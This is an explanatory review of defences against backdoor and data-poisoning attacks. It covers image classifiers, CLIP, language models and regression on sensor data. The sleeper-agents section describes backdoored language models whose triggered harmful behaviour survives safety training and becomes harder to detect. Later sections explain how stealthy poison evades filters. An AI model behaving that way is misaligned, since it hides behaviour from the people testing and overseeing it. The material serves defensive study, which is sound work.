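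The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review preferred a narrower claim, that robust models pick up triggers more readily when the poisoned pictures are correctly labelled. A later experiment, in the thesis *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), seems to fit that claim. A backdoor succeeded every time after ordinary training and at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. At the lowest level of poisoning, the adversarially trained model misclassified 7% of its training set, compared with 1% for the ordinary one. One would expect this if the poisoned records had false labels and adversarial training kept the model from fitting them.

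Like Weng's team, Gao and colleagues found that patch triggers became more successful as the pixel budget rose to 12 levels. But they call the earlier finding incomplete, because success fell again with a larger budget and spatial training showed no such rise. Their claim that the earlier work ignored the effect of the budget isn't quite right, because Weng and colleagues did try 16 levels on CIFAR-10. The backdoor still succeeded 100% of the time, and accuracy fell to 62.8%.

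The poisoning rate may not explain this disagreement. Weng's team reports poisoning 5% of training examples and Gao's team 0.5%, but all of Weng's poisoned examples came from the target class. A single ImageNet class holds only about 0.1% of the pictures, so Weng's 5% on that dataset must be a share of the class. If the same is true for CIFAR-10, both teams poisoned 250 pictures there. The teams also used different networks and training settings. Until someone isolates the cause, a defender can't count on a larger pixel budget to remove a patch trigger.

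In Weng's experiments, adversarial training also made two filters less reliable at finding the poison, but it improved a defence that reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. With a complex watermark as the trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded after this repair 39.3% of the time on an ordinary model and 1.2% of the time on an adversarially trained one. But the ordinary models had learned from falsely labelled poison and the adversarially trained ones from correctly labelled poison, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

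### Taking the simulated changes from the suspect model

A defender can search a trained model for changes to which it is unusually sensitive, without having to guess what the trigger looks like. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, describes several such methods. One looks for any small change that makes the model err, because its developers had observed that a backdoored model's errors tend to produce the attacker's label. However, when Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of search on backdoored CIFAR-10 models in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, the attacker's label was among the least common results.

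The method in *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does not need to find the attacker's label. It repairs CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in a shared mathematical space. It alters each clean picture in two ways, once by slightly changing all the pixels and once by adding a square patch, and chooses each alteration to move the picture's representation as far as possible. It then retrains the model to bring both altered versions back to the original representation, while keeping pictures matched with their captions.

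The team removed each part in turn to see what it contributed. The figures are attack success rates after the repair.

| Simulated changes | Patch trigger | Trigger spread over the whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| None, only clean pictures and captions | 99.90% | 73.87% |
| Whole picture only | 99.84% | 0.97% |
| Patch only | 0.31% | 36.63% |
| Both | 0.82% | 0.63% |

This is the clearest measurement of how much a wrong guess weakens the defence. Simulating only whole-picture changes left the patch backdoor almost intact. The guess did not have to be exact, though. The real patch was 16 by 16 pixels and in a corner, but a 32-by-32 patch in the centre was enough to expose the attacker's label. Retraining with 16-by-16 patches left the attack working 6.64% of the time, while every larger size tested brought that below 1%, so it was safer to overestimate the size.

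With both kinds of change, the repair cut the success rate of all six attacks to below 1% on two versions of CLIP. Accuracy hardly changed in most tests on one version and fell by up to about six percentage points on the other. Two adaptive attacks designed by the same team also succeeded less than 1% of the time after the repair. The main practical constraint is the need for clean data. The method used 20,000 clean pictures, and with only 1,000, the whole-picture trigger still succeeded 87.59% of the time.

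A backdoor may remain even when its original trigger rarely works. Abad and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 models with two published methods, including neural attention distillation, until the original trigger worked no more than 21% of the time. Other changes to the pictures still produced the attacker's label in 63% to 87% of attempts. These changes were fairly large, up to 32 levels, and fitted to each picture, so some of the successes may be ordinary evasion. The researchers tried to rule this out by steering the changes along the same internal direction as the original trigger. Their result still matters for the comparisons above because Gao's and Wang's teams measured success with the original trigger.

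### Sleeper agents and later work on language models

Adversarial training for a language model usually involves generating prompts that make the model misbehave and training it to respond properly to them. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, tested this on models with planted backdoors, including one that repeated a hateful sentence whenever a deployment tag came before the user's prompt. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive adversarial training, and in some cases the models became better at recognising their triggers. This made the remaining bad behaviour harder to find in testing.

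Whether adversarial training removes the behaviour linked to a hidden trigger may depend on how closely the simulated changes match that trigger. If the search finds prompts that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself, training penalises the behaviour only on those similar prompts. The model can then learn to limit the behaviour to a narrower set of prompts without losing it.

Later results make the finding look less general. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a method that disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompt, so the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger's wording. The method largely worked on five backdoored models, but the defender needed a rough idea of the harmful response.

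*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Llama models, found that whether a backdoor could be removed depended on the model, the optimiser used to install the backdoor and how the training examples were written. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three large models but failed on the other two. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the behaviour in all three, but it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. One smaller model resisted both treatments. The replication didn't repeat the adversarial training, so it doesn't test the claim that such training makes models better at recognising their trigger.

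Newer methods use triggers that the defender plants. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors into language models and trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. On one Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Further training on clean text did not. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of others. The team suggests that a developer could plant known backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of also suppressing an attacker's. However, all the triggers consisted of three unusual words, so it is unclear whether the effect carries over to other kinds of trigger.

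Text triggers can be sentence structures or writing styles as well as inserted words, as *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) notes. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reports encouraging results against several types, including inserted words and sentence structures. Its defence, which adds the defender's own triggers to 1% of the training data, cut attack success to nearly zero. A defender may sometimes not need to guess the trigger, because *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and that simple prompting can often extract them with the trigger included.

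### Choosing changes without knowing the trigger

For image models, the experiments support simulating at least two kinds of change together: slight changes to all the pixels, and changes that distort or replace a small area. Simulated patches should be larger than the expected trigger. The vehicle classifier would then have some protection against both a faint overlay and a painted square.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, also lists triggers that would remain, including patterns hidden in an image's frequencies and everyday objects such as glasses. Slight pixel changes and small distortions cannot simulate adding glasses to a face, and neither Gao's team nor Wang's tested a trigger of that kind. Simulating larger changes could make a classifier ignore features it needs. For example, one trained to ignore anything on a vehicle's roof might also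 ignore a genuine marking there.

If the guess is wrong, adversarial training lowers the model's accuracy without removing the backdoor. In Gao's test with a budget of 12 levels, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points and the trigger still worked every time. Before choosing a method, the owner can plant several kinds of trigger in a copy of the training data and measure which ones still work after training, though this tests only the triggers the owner thought to plant.

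## Filtering suspicious images, and an independent re-test of published defences

Adversarial training works best when the owner guesses roughly what the trigger looks like. Filters don't need that guess because they look for traces that poisoned pictures leave inside a network. The owner trains a first network on the suspect data, uses it to pick out suspicious pictures, removes them and trains again.

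The traces exist because a network can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. It labels a real truck "truck" because of the cab and load bed, and a poisoned armoured vehicle "truck" because of the orange square, while still detecting the features of an armoured vehicle. The output is the same, but the numbers in the layers just before it, called activations, differ. Together, the activations of a late layer form the network's representation of the picture.

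### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter that needs no clean reference set.

1. The owner trains the network on the suspect data.
2. A program runs every training picture through the network and records the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. It handles each label separately and compresses each picture's activations to ten numbers, because distances become less informative when there are thousands of dimensions.
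4. It splits the pictures of each label into two groups with k-means, a procedure that puts each picture in the group with the nearest average.
5. It decides whether either group is poison.

The last step is needed because k-means always produces two groups, even from clean data. One test compares the sizes of the groups. In the experiments, most classes with 15% poison split 15 to 85, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30 to 70. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, but a varied class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports overlapping scores, though for weaknesses that arose in ordinary training, which the filter was not designed to find.

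Chen and colleagues recommend a slower test, in which the owner trains a new network without one of the groups and then uses it to label the pictures in that group. If it labels most of the removed "trucks" as armoured vehicles, the group is probably poison. This test was correct for every class they tried.

On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the two groups separated poisoned from clean pictures with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave 58.61%, so the accuracy depends largely on using the network's representation. The filter also separated poisoned traffic signs and film reviews perfectly. However, the tests used large shares of poison, and on the traffic signs the team could not plant a backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned.

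An owner who finds poisoned images can correct their labels instead of discarding them. For the digits, further training on the relabelled images took 14 passes, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the whole dataset.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each picture a score instead of splitting the class into groups. Take n pictures with the same label. Let rᵢ be the network's representation of picture i, written as a list of numbers, and let r̄ be the average of these lists. The covariance matrix

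$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)(r_i-\bar r)^{\top}$$

describes how the numbers vary together. Its top singular vector, v, is the direction in which the representations are most spread out. The outlier score of a picture is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose that 95 clean pictures all lie at 0 along v and five poisoned ones all lie at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean picture scores 0.25 and each poisoned one scores 90.25. These numbers are invented, and real pictures would be more scattered.

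The poison also helps to determine v. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, and δ is the gap between the average poisoned and the average clean representation, the poison adds ε(1−ε)δδᵀ to the covariance matrix. This stretches the spread along δ and pulls v towards it. Tran and colleagues prove that a threshold exists which puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side, provided that

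$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If a tenth of the class is poisoned, the gap must be about 8σ. If a hundredth is poisoned, it must be about 24σ. The filter can succeed with smaller gaps than the proof requires, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

The owner must assume a maximum number of poisoned pictures, and the program removes one and a half times that number from every class. With an assumed maximum of 250 on CIFAR-10, it removes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 are clean. In Tran's experiments, accuracy after retraining was still between 92% and 93%, about the same as for a network trained on clean data.

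### STRIP: screening pictures in use

Both of these filters need the training data, which the buyer of a finished model may never see. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead screens each incoming picture, and needs only the model's outputs and a small set of clean pictures.

When a photograph arrives, the program blends copies of it with many different clean pictures and runs each blend through the model. The model's labels vary across the blends if the photograph shows an ordinary armoured vehicle. But if the vehicle has the orange square on its roof, and the square survives blending, the model keeps labelling the blends "truck".

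STRIP measures this variation by entropy, which is low when the labels are predictable. Labels spread evenly over four classes have an entropy of 2 bits, and the entropy is 0 if every blend gets the same label. STRIP raises an alarm when the entropy falls below a threshold.

STRIP missed fewer than 1% of the pictures with triggers overall in tests on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, when the team set it to reject 1% of clean ones. Because it does not look for a small patch, it also works on triggers that cover the whole picture. But it relies on the trigger overriding the rest of the picture. A trigger that works only on armoured vehicles, or that fades when blended with other pictures, could leave the model's answers varied enough to avoid an alarm. At a 1% false positive rate, a system that processes 10,000 clean photographs a day would also raise 100 false alarms daily.

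### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose an owner has 100,000 training images, of which 500 are poisoned. A filter catches 95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. These numbers are invented.

| | Poisoned images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 500 | 99,500 |
| Removed | 475 | 4,975 |
| Left for training | 25 | 94,525 |

About 91% of the removed images are clean, and the poisoning rate falls from 0.5% to about 0.026%.

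Whether the remaining 25 matter depends on the attack. In the worst of Tran's reported runs, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned pictures. Those 57 were too few to teach the network that attack's simple trigger, which worked only 2.0% of the time after retraining, compared with 1.2% on a network trained without poison.

Other triggers need fewer examples. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) tested one called Narcissus, which the attacker optimises in advance. With 25 poisoned pictures among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, it succeeded 75.6% of the time. The 25 survivors in the invented example make up about half as large a share of their dataset, so they might not be enough, but an owner can't dismiss them just because there are few of them.

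The filter missed the remaining 25 poisoned images because they resemble clean pictures more than the other 475 do, and an attacker who knows the filter would try to make all 500 like that. The 4,975 clean images lost are unlikely to be a random sample, and for the vehicle classifier they might include most of the photographs taken in snow. Alex and colleagues warn that removing examples can do the most harm to classes with few pictures.

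### Several attacks at once

Alex and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had tested defences against more than one backdoor attack at a time. They argued that data collected from the web could contain poison from several attackers, so they poisoned CIFAR-10 with seven attacks at once, each with a different target label. Accuracy on clean images was 91.76%, almost the same as with a single attack. They repeated the experiment with six attacks on a German traffic-sign dataset. The figures below are average attack success rates.

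| Defence | CIFAR-10, one attack at a time | CIFAR-10, seven together | Traffic signs, one attack at a time | Traffic signs, six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.20% | 81.12% | 74.41% | 89.24% |
| Activation clustering | 66.25% | 83.23% | 59.50% | 88.84% |
| Spectral signatures | 21.69% | 46.36% | 50.87% | 80.79% |
| BaDLoss | 4.02% | 7.98% | 32.70% | 10.29% |

Some of the changes were large. Spectral signatures cut the success rate of a faint dimple pattern on CIFAR-10 to 1.87% when it was the only attack, but the pattern succeeded 99.80% of the time when the other six attacks were present. The filter examines each class separately and every attack had its own target class, so one attack's poisoned images can't simply have hidden another's. Presumably the extra attacks changed how the network represented the images, but the paper includes no test of this.

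The comparison is somewhat unfair to activation clustering because the team used the silhouette score with its default settings instead of the slower test that Chen and colleagues had recommended, which retrains the network.

BaDLoss, the team's own defence, records how the loss on each picture changes over 30 passes through the data, compares that record with those of 250 pictures known to be clean, and discards the 40% of pictures that differ most. It gave by far the best protection on CIFAR-10, though accuracy on clean pictures fell to 88.43% with all seven attacks present. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could design poison that the network learns at the same pace as clean pictures.

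### The re-test of published defences

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

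The team then tested a selection of the defences itself (16 according to the paper's abstract, 15 according to its main text). The tests covered three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K), four networks, five attacks, and poisoning rates of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The team ran more than 3,000 experiments, and the successful ones took over 170 days of computing. The defences included spectral signatures but not activation clustering or STRIP.

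Several defences did well on MNIST. One of the best was PDB, in which the defender plants their own backdoor during training to counter the attacker's. It kept accuracy near 99% and attack success below 10% on average. Results on the larger datasets, shown here as averages over the networks and attacks, were very different.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: accuracy with no attack | CIFAR-100: attack success at 0.5% poison | CIFAR-100: attack success at 20% poison | ImageNet-1K: accuracy with no attack | ImageNet-1K: attack success at 5% poison |
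|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 41.4% | 95.3% | 0.1% | 97.7% |
| Incompatibility clustering | 69.2% | 55.9% | 95.1% | – | – |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 8.3% | 68.3% | 70.9% | 0.5% |
| Neural attention distillation | 68.3% | 32.0% | 25.0% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 34.3% | 20.7% | – | – |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 24.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% | 4.4% |

With neither a defence nor an attack, the four networks averaged 79.9% on CIFAR-100 and about 69% on ImageNet-1K. Every defence in the table therefore lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 even when there was nothing to defend against. PDB cost about eight percentage points and I-BAU, which repairs a finished model, about 40. On ImageNet-1K, neural attention distillation reduced the networks to guessing, since 0.1% is what chance gives with 1,000 classes. (The averages leave out failed runs, so small differences mean little.)

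Metasift, which searches the suspect data for a subset likely to be clean, was the only defence that protected the ImageNet-1K networks while keeping them usable. Accuracy stayed at roughly 66% to 80% on all four networks, and the attack success rate was at most about 1%. But on CIFAR-100, Metasift left the networks almost useless. Choosing a defence based on either dataset alone would therefore have led to a poor choice for the other.

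The incompatibility clustering filter had performed well in its developers' own tests, including one against an adaptive attacker. In the re-test on CIFAR-100, the plain patch attack BadNets still succeeded against it 93.8% of the time. Both the filter and PDB failed to finish within ten hours in some runs, and the ImageNet-1K results include neither.

The defences' performance also depended on the type of network. Three of the four networks were convolutional, the kind on which researchers have developed most of these defences. The fourth, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. On networks trained on CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace cut attack success to about 7% for one convolutional network but only to about 51% for the transformer, and many other defences also did worst on the transformer. On ImageNet-1K, however,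 the transformer combined with Metasift gave one of the best results.

### Why more poison defeated the filters

Attack success against the spectral signatures filter on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.4% to 95.3% as the poison rate increased from 0.5% to 20%, although the method's formula suggests that more poison should make filtering easier. Part of the rise may come from the attacks themselves. They generally get stronger with more poison, and WaNet, for instance, succeeded in fewer than half of attempts on each network even without a defence.

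Class size is another possible explanation, which Abad and colleagues do not discuss. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class. If an attacker gives all the poison one target label, a poisoning rate of 1% puts about as many poisoned pictures as clean ones into that class. At 20%, there are 10,000 poisoned pictures for 500 clean ones. Spectral signatures relies on poison being the minority, so here the clean pictures are the outliers and the filter tends to remove them first. On ImageNet-1K, poison would outnumber the clean pictures of the target class even at a rate of 0.5%.

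These tests therefore broke a condition that the filter's developers had stated. That counts in the method's favour, but it is little help to an owner, who doesn't know the poisoning rate either. An owner could notice a class that had suddenly grown to 20 times its normal size, but one that had grown by half would be harder to spot.

The filter left networks with 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet-1K when there was no attack, but 14% to 16% on poisoned data. Unsuitable settings seem a likely cause. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code. They consider this the only fair and realistic choice, though they say it probably made several defences look worse than they could be. An owner facing an unknown attack has no examples of the poison to tune against, but can still check the accuracy of a model trained on the filtered data and reject settings that ruin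 it.

The result of a single run can also be misleading. When the team repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

### Where the filters still work

The developers got their best results when the attack used a fixed trigger and false labels, the poison made up a noticeable minority of one class, and the network had learned the backdoor well. Tran and colleagues used single pixels and small X and L shapes as triggers, with poison equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. Before filtering, the triggers worked 74% to 100% of the time. After filtering and retraining, their success rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate on a network trained without the poison. The filter still worked when the team merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to make the clean pictures more varied.

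Alex and colleagues' tests with one attack at a time partly confirm this. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures cut the success rate of a single-pixel trigger from 67.12% to 1.32%, and that of a random noise overlay from 99.99% to 1.82%, but a four-pixel checkerboard still worked 88.62% of the time. On the traffic signs, the filter stopped the checkerboard almost completely, but the noise overlay still worked 97.04% of the time.

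Activation clustering seems to need a more distinct trigger. According to the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 pictures separate poorly in the network's representation when the trigger is a single pixel. In Alex's tests, that kind of trigger still worked 54.57% of the time after clustering, although clustering did remove the checkerboard from the traffic signs.

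Poisoned pictures are often harder to find when their labels are correct, because they then resemble the rest of their class. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the spectral signatures filter found none of the poisoned pictures for most pairs of classes, even though the testers specified which class to search. But in Geiping's comparison, the same filter stopped Bullseye Polytope, an attack whose tightly clustered poisoned pictures also have correct labels. The filter needs a gap between poisoned and clean pictures inside the network, and false labels are the most common but not the only cause of that gap.

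Developers are still adapting the spectral signature method to new kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code. The backdoors in these models succeeded every time, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

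## Screening sensor readings before a forecasting model is trained

The image filters rely on a gap between poisoned and clean pictures. Many industrial models use regression, which predicts a number, such as tomorrow's electricity load, the wear on a bearing or the quality of a batch of steel, instead of a class. An attacker who poisons a regression model's training data can choose how far each false number is from the true one, and so control the size of the gap.

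### When the label is a number

A person checking photographs can see that an armoured vehicle has been labelled "truck", but cannot tell from a load reading of 11 megawatts that the true value was 10. Genuine readings also scatter, because sensors are noisy and the model's inputs never include everything that affects the load, so a false reading within that scatter looks like any other. Activation clustering and spectral signatures are of little direct help because they compare records that share a label, and continuous measurements have no such groups.

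Training usually minimises the mean squared error:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2,\qquad r_i = y_i - f_\theta(x_i)$$

Here yᵢ is the recorded number, and the residual rᵢ is the gap between it and the model's prediction. Squaring gives large residuals a disproportionate influence. The simplest model has no inputs and always predicts the same number. The average minimises the squared error, so if nine readings are 10 and a poisoned one is 60, the model predicts 15.

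### Huber loss, TRIM and SEVER

Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, keeps every record but limits how hard each can pull on the model:

$$L_k(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r|\le k\\[2pt] k|r|-\tfrac12 k^2 & \text{if } |r|>k\end{cases}$$

The slope of a reading's loss determines how strongly that reading affects the prediction. Under squared error, the slope keeps growing with the residual, but under Huber loss it stops growing once the residual reaches a threshold, k. If nine clean readings are 10, one poisoned reading is 60 and k = 1, the poisoned reading raises the prediction c with a weight of 1, and the clean readings lower it with a combined weight of 9(c − 10). The two are equal when c is about 10.11.

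TRIM removes records altogether. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed it as a search for the m records that a model can fit best:

$$\min_{\theta,\;|I|=m}\;\sum_{i\in I} r_i^2$$

1. The owner estimates how many records are poisoned, which fixes the number m to keep.
2. The program fits a model to m records chosen at random.
3. It computes the residual of every record under that model, including the records it left out.
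4. It keeps the m records with the smallest residuals and fits the model again.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the fit stops improving.

In the example, a first fit to all ten readings gives 15. The honest readings then have residuals of magnitude 5, and the poisoned one has a residual of 45. Dropping the reading with the largest residual restores the average to 10.

Jagielski and colleagues report that TRIM kept the mean squared error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's for every attack, model and dataset they tried. But the method needs the estimate in step 1. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, ran TRIM with assumed poisoning levels from 0% to 10% and found that its success depended heavily on the guess. The error rose when a low guess left poison in the data, and also when a high guess discarded clean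 records that the model needed.

SEVER, from Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, looks for records whose gradients would move the parameters in an unusual way. The program fits a model, computes the gradient gᵢ of each record and applies the spectral signatures formula, with gradients in place of the network's representations:

$$\tau_i=\big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here ḡ is the average gradient and v is the direction in which the gradients vary most. The program removes the records with the highest scores and fits the model again.

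In a linear model, the gradient is proportional to the residual multiplied by the inputs. SEVER can therefore flag a record with a moderate residual if its inputs are extreme, such as a load reading from the hottest day of the year, which strongly influences the slope of the fitted line. The example with ten readings has no inputs, so SEVER uses only the residual and also removes the 60.

On a drug-design dataset with 10% of the records corrupted, SEVER brought the mean squared error to 1.42. The other methods in the comparison had errors between 1.51 and 2.33, and the error without corruption was 1.23.

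### Poison inside the normal range

Now suppose the honest readings vary, with three at 9, three at 10 and three at 11, so the average is still 10. If the attacker adds three readings of 11, the average rises to 10.25.

The three honest readings of 9 are the furthest from the initial average of 10.25. TRIM, set to the correct number of poisoned readings, three, therefore removes the 9s and keeps all the poisoned readings. The average of the remaining nine readings is 10.67. Refitting doesn't correct the mistake, because the 9s are even further from the new average. SEVER, set to remove three readings, also removes the 9s. Huber loss with k = 1 limits the influence of only the 9s, which also moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

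| Method | One poisoned reading of 60 | Three poisoned readings of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15 | 10.25 |
| Huber loss, k = 1 | 10.11 | 10.33 |
| TRIM | 10 | 10.67 |
| SEVER | 10 | 10.67 |

The poisoned 11s are identical to the genuine ones, so no method that uses only these values could separate them. Imitating genuine readings also makes the attack much weaker. Three poisoned readings shift the undefended average by 0.25, whereas the single reading of 60 shifted it by 5.

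### An attack with adjustable stealth

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested this kind of attack on real datasets. The team included a researcher from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their attacker chooses poisoned records to maximise

$$\alpha\,E-(1-\alpha)\,R$$

where E is the trained model's error on clean data and R is the risk of detection. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about staying hidden. The team divides both quantities by reference values, because otherwise one of them dominates and the poison jumps abruptly from far outside the honest data to inside it.

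The team measures R against the line that a model would learn from clean data. It shifts this line up by σ, the standard deviation of the clean residuals, and down by the same amount, then multiplies the poison's squared errors from the two shifted lines. For a single poisoned record with residual r from the clean line, this product is proportional to

$$(r-\sigma)^2(r+\sigma)^2=(r^2-\sigma^2)^2$$

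It is zero when the record lies exactly one standard deviation from the line. If the noise is normally distributed, about a third of clean records lie farther from the line, so a filter that removes the largest residuals would remove those records before this one.

The experiments used four datasets: loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. Their training sets ranged from 253 to 9,868 records. The team attacked linear regression on all four, and small neural networks with two hidden layers on the loan and heart-disease data. The poisoning rate ranged from 0% to 45%. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence, so the attacks were not adaptive.

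Without a defence, the error rose with α, which means that hiding the poison did reduce the damage. It was also larger for the neural networks than for linear regression. To judge each defence, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues calculated how much it reduced the error:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{E_{\text{no defence}}-E_{\text{defence}}}{E_{\text{no defence}}}\times 100\%$$

A negative gain means the owner would have done better to train on the poisoned data without a defence. At α = 0.1, the gain was negative for most defences. Even at α = 1, where the poison is easiest to spot, some defences helped only when the poisoning rate was below roughly 15% and increased the error at higher rates. Huber loss performed poorly at every level of stealth on all datasets except appliances. On the loan data, the defences generally did worse with neural networks than with linear regression.

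Besides stealth, high poisoning rates are a problem because the poisoned records pull the fitted model so far towards themselves that clean records have the larger residuals. In an artificial example with one input, TRIM began to miss poisoned records at a poisoning rate of around 24%, although it had been given their exact number.

The team set the defences that need a fixed quota to reject 40% of the records, whatever the true poisoning rate, which probably made them look worse. When 5% of the records are poisoned, at least seven in eight of those rejected are clean. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger had already found that rejecting too much raises the error, so a smaller quota might avoid some of the harm, but it would also leave more poisoned records in the data if the attack turned out to be large.

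Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that poisoning rates above 20% are realistic for sensors. A site often buys its devices from only a few suppliers, so many share the same vulnerabilities, and compromising more of them takes the attacker little extra effort. The attacker can then alter many readings slightly instead of a few heavily.

The tests were also simpler than factory conditions because the team split each dataset at random to keep gradual changes over time from affecting the comparison. Real machines age and their readings drift, which makes an attack easier to hide, especially where a plant keeps retraining its attack detector on live data.

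### BayesClean

The same team proposes a defence, BayesClean, that needs neither a quota nor a clean reference set. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a spread as well as a value. For a record with inputs x, the spread is

$$\sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{\beta}+x^{\top}\Sigma\,x$$

The first term is the noise in the data, and the second is the uncertainty in the model's parameters, which Σ describes. BayesClean accepts records within 0.5 times the spread of the prediction, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 times the spread for inspection, and rejects those further away. The team used the same limits for every dataset and, in the experiments, discarded the flagged records as well.

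Poisoned records that don't follow the honest pattern add scatter, which raises the estimated noise and widens the limits. BayesClean can then keep more records, while TRIM must remove a fixed number however ordinary they look. This presumably explains why BayesClean's gain was steadier as the poisoning rate rose. It did about as well as the other defences when poison was scarce and conspicuous, and better than most of them when the rate exceeded 20% to 30%, even against stealthy attacks.

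Even when nobody attacks, the narrow limits may flag too many records to inspect by hand. If the noise is normally distributed and the limits are half a standard deviation above and below the prediction, about 62% of clean records fall outside them. Discarding these records evenly from both sides would hardly change a fitted straight line, though.

An older method called DUTI, which searches for the records that most affect the error on a small trusted set, also performed well except on house prices. The trusted set was about 3% of the size of the training data, which for house prices meant only eight records. DUTI may therefore be a good alternative to BayesClean for a plant that can verify a few hundred readings with a calibrated instrument. BayesClean was tested only against attackers who didn't know about it.

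### Tests on electricity data

None of those four datasets comes from an industrial process. Evidence from electricity forecasting is closer to real operation. The direction of the error matters there because inflated load readings lead an operator to buy too much power, while deflated ones raise the risk of brownouts.

Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, used hourly load and temperature data from ISO New England, the region's grid operator. They trained a linear model on 2013 and 2014 and tested it on 2015, for eight zones and two combined areas. Its 285 inputs describe the temperature, the calendar and the long-term trend. Their defence estimates a false component zᵢ for each reading while it fits the model's parameters w:

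$$\min_{w,z}\;\tfrac12\lVert y-Xw-z\rVert_2^2+\delta\left\lVert\frac{z}{y-Xw}\right\rVert_1$$

X holds the inputs, and the division applies to each reading separately. The second term adds roughly δ for each reading that the model treats as false, however large the error. A reading has its normal influence as long as its residual r is below √δ. Beyond that, its influence is δ²/r³, so it shrinks rapidly rather than levelling off as under Huber loss. With δ = 1, a reading with a residual of 50 has almost no influence.

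Without an attack, a two-stage version of the method had an average error of 4.10% of the load, practically the same as ordinary regression. Song and Wang report that this version also made forecasts substantially more robust to false data, but their paper is an unfinished preprint with a placeholder for a conclusion.

The simulated attack on real grid data is crude. It changes up to 80% of the hourly readings, chosen at random, raising or lowering each by a random percentage. An attacker able to change that many readings could choose them more carefully, for instance by adding a few per cent to every hot afternoon, and the method might not detect it. In the paper's simulations, the method worked reliably when √δ was about 1.7 to 2.4 times the standard deviation of the noise, so a reading shifted by one standard deviation would usually keep its full influence.

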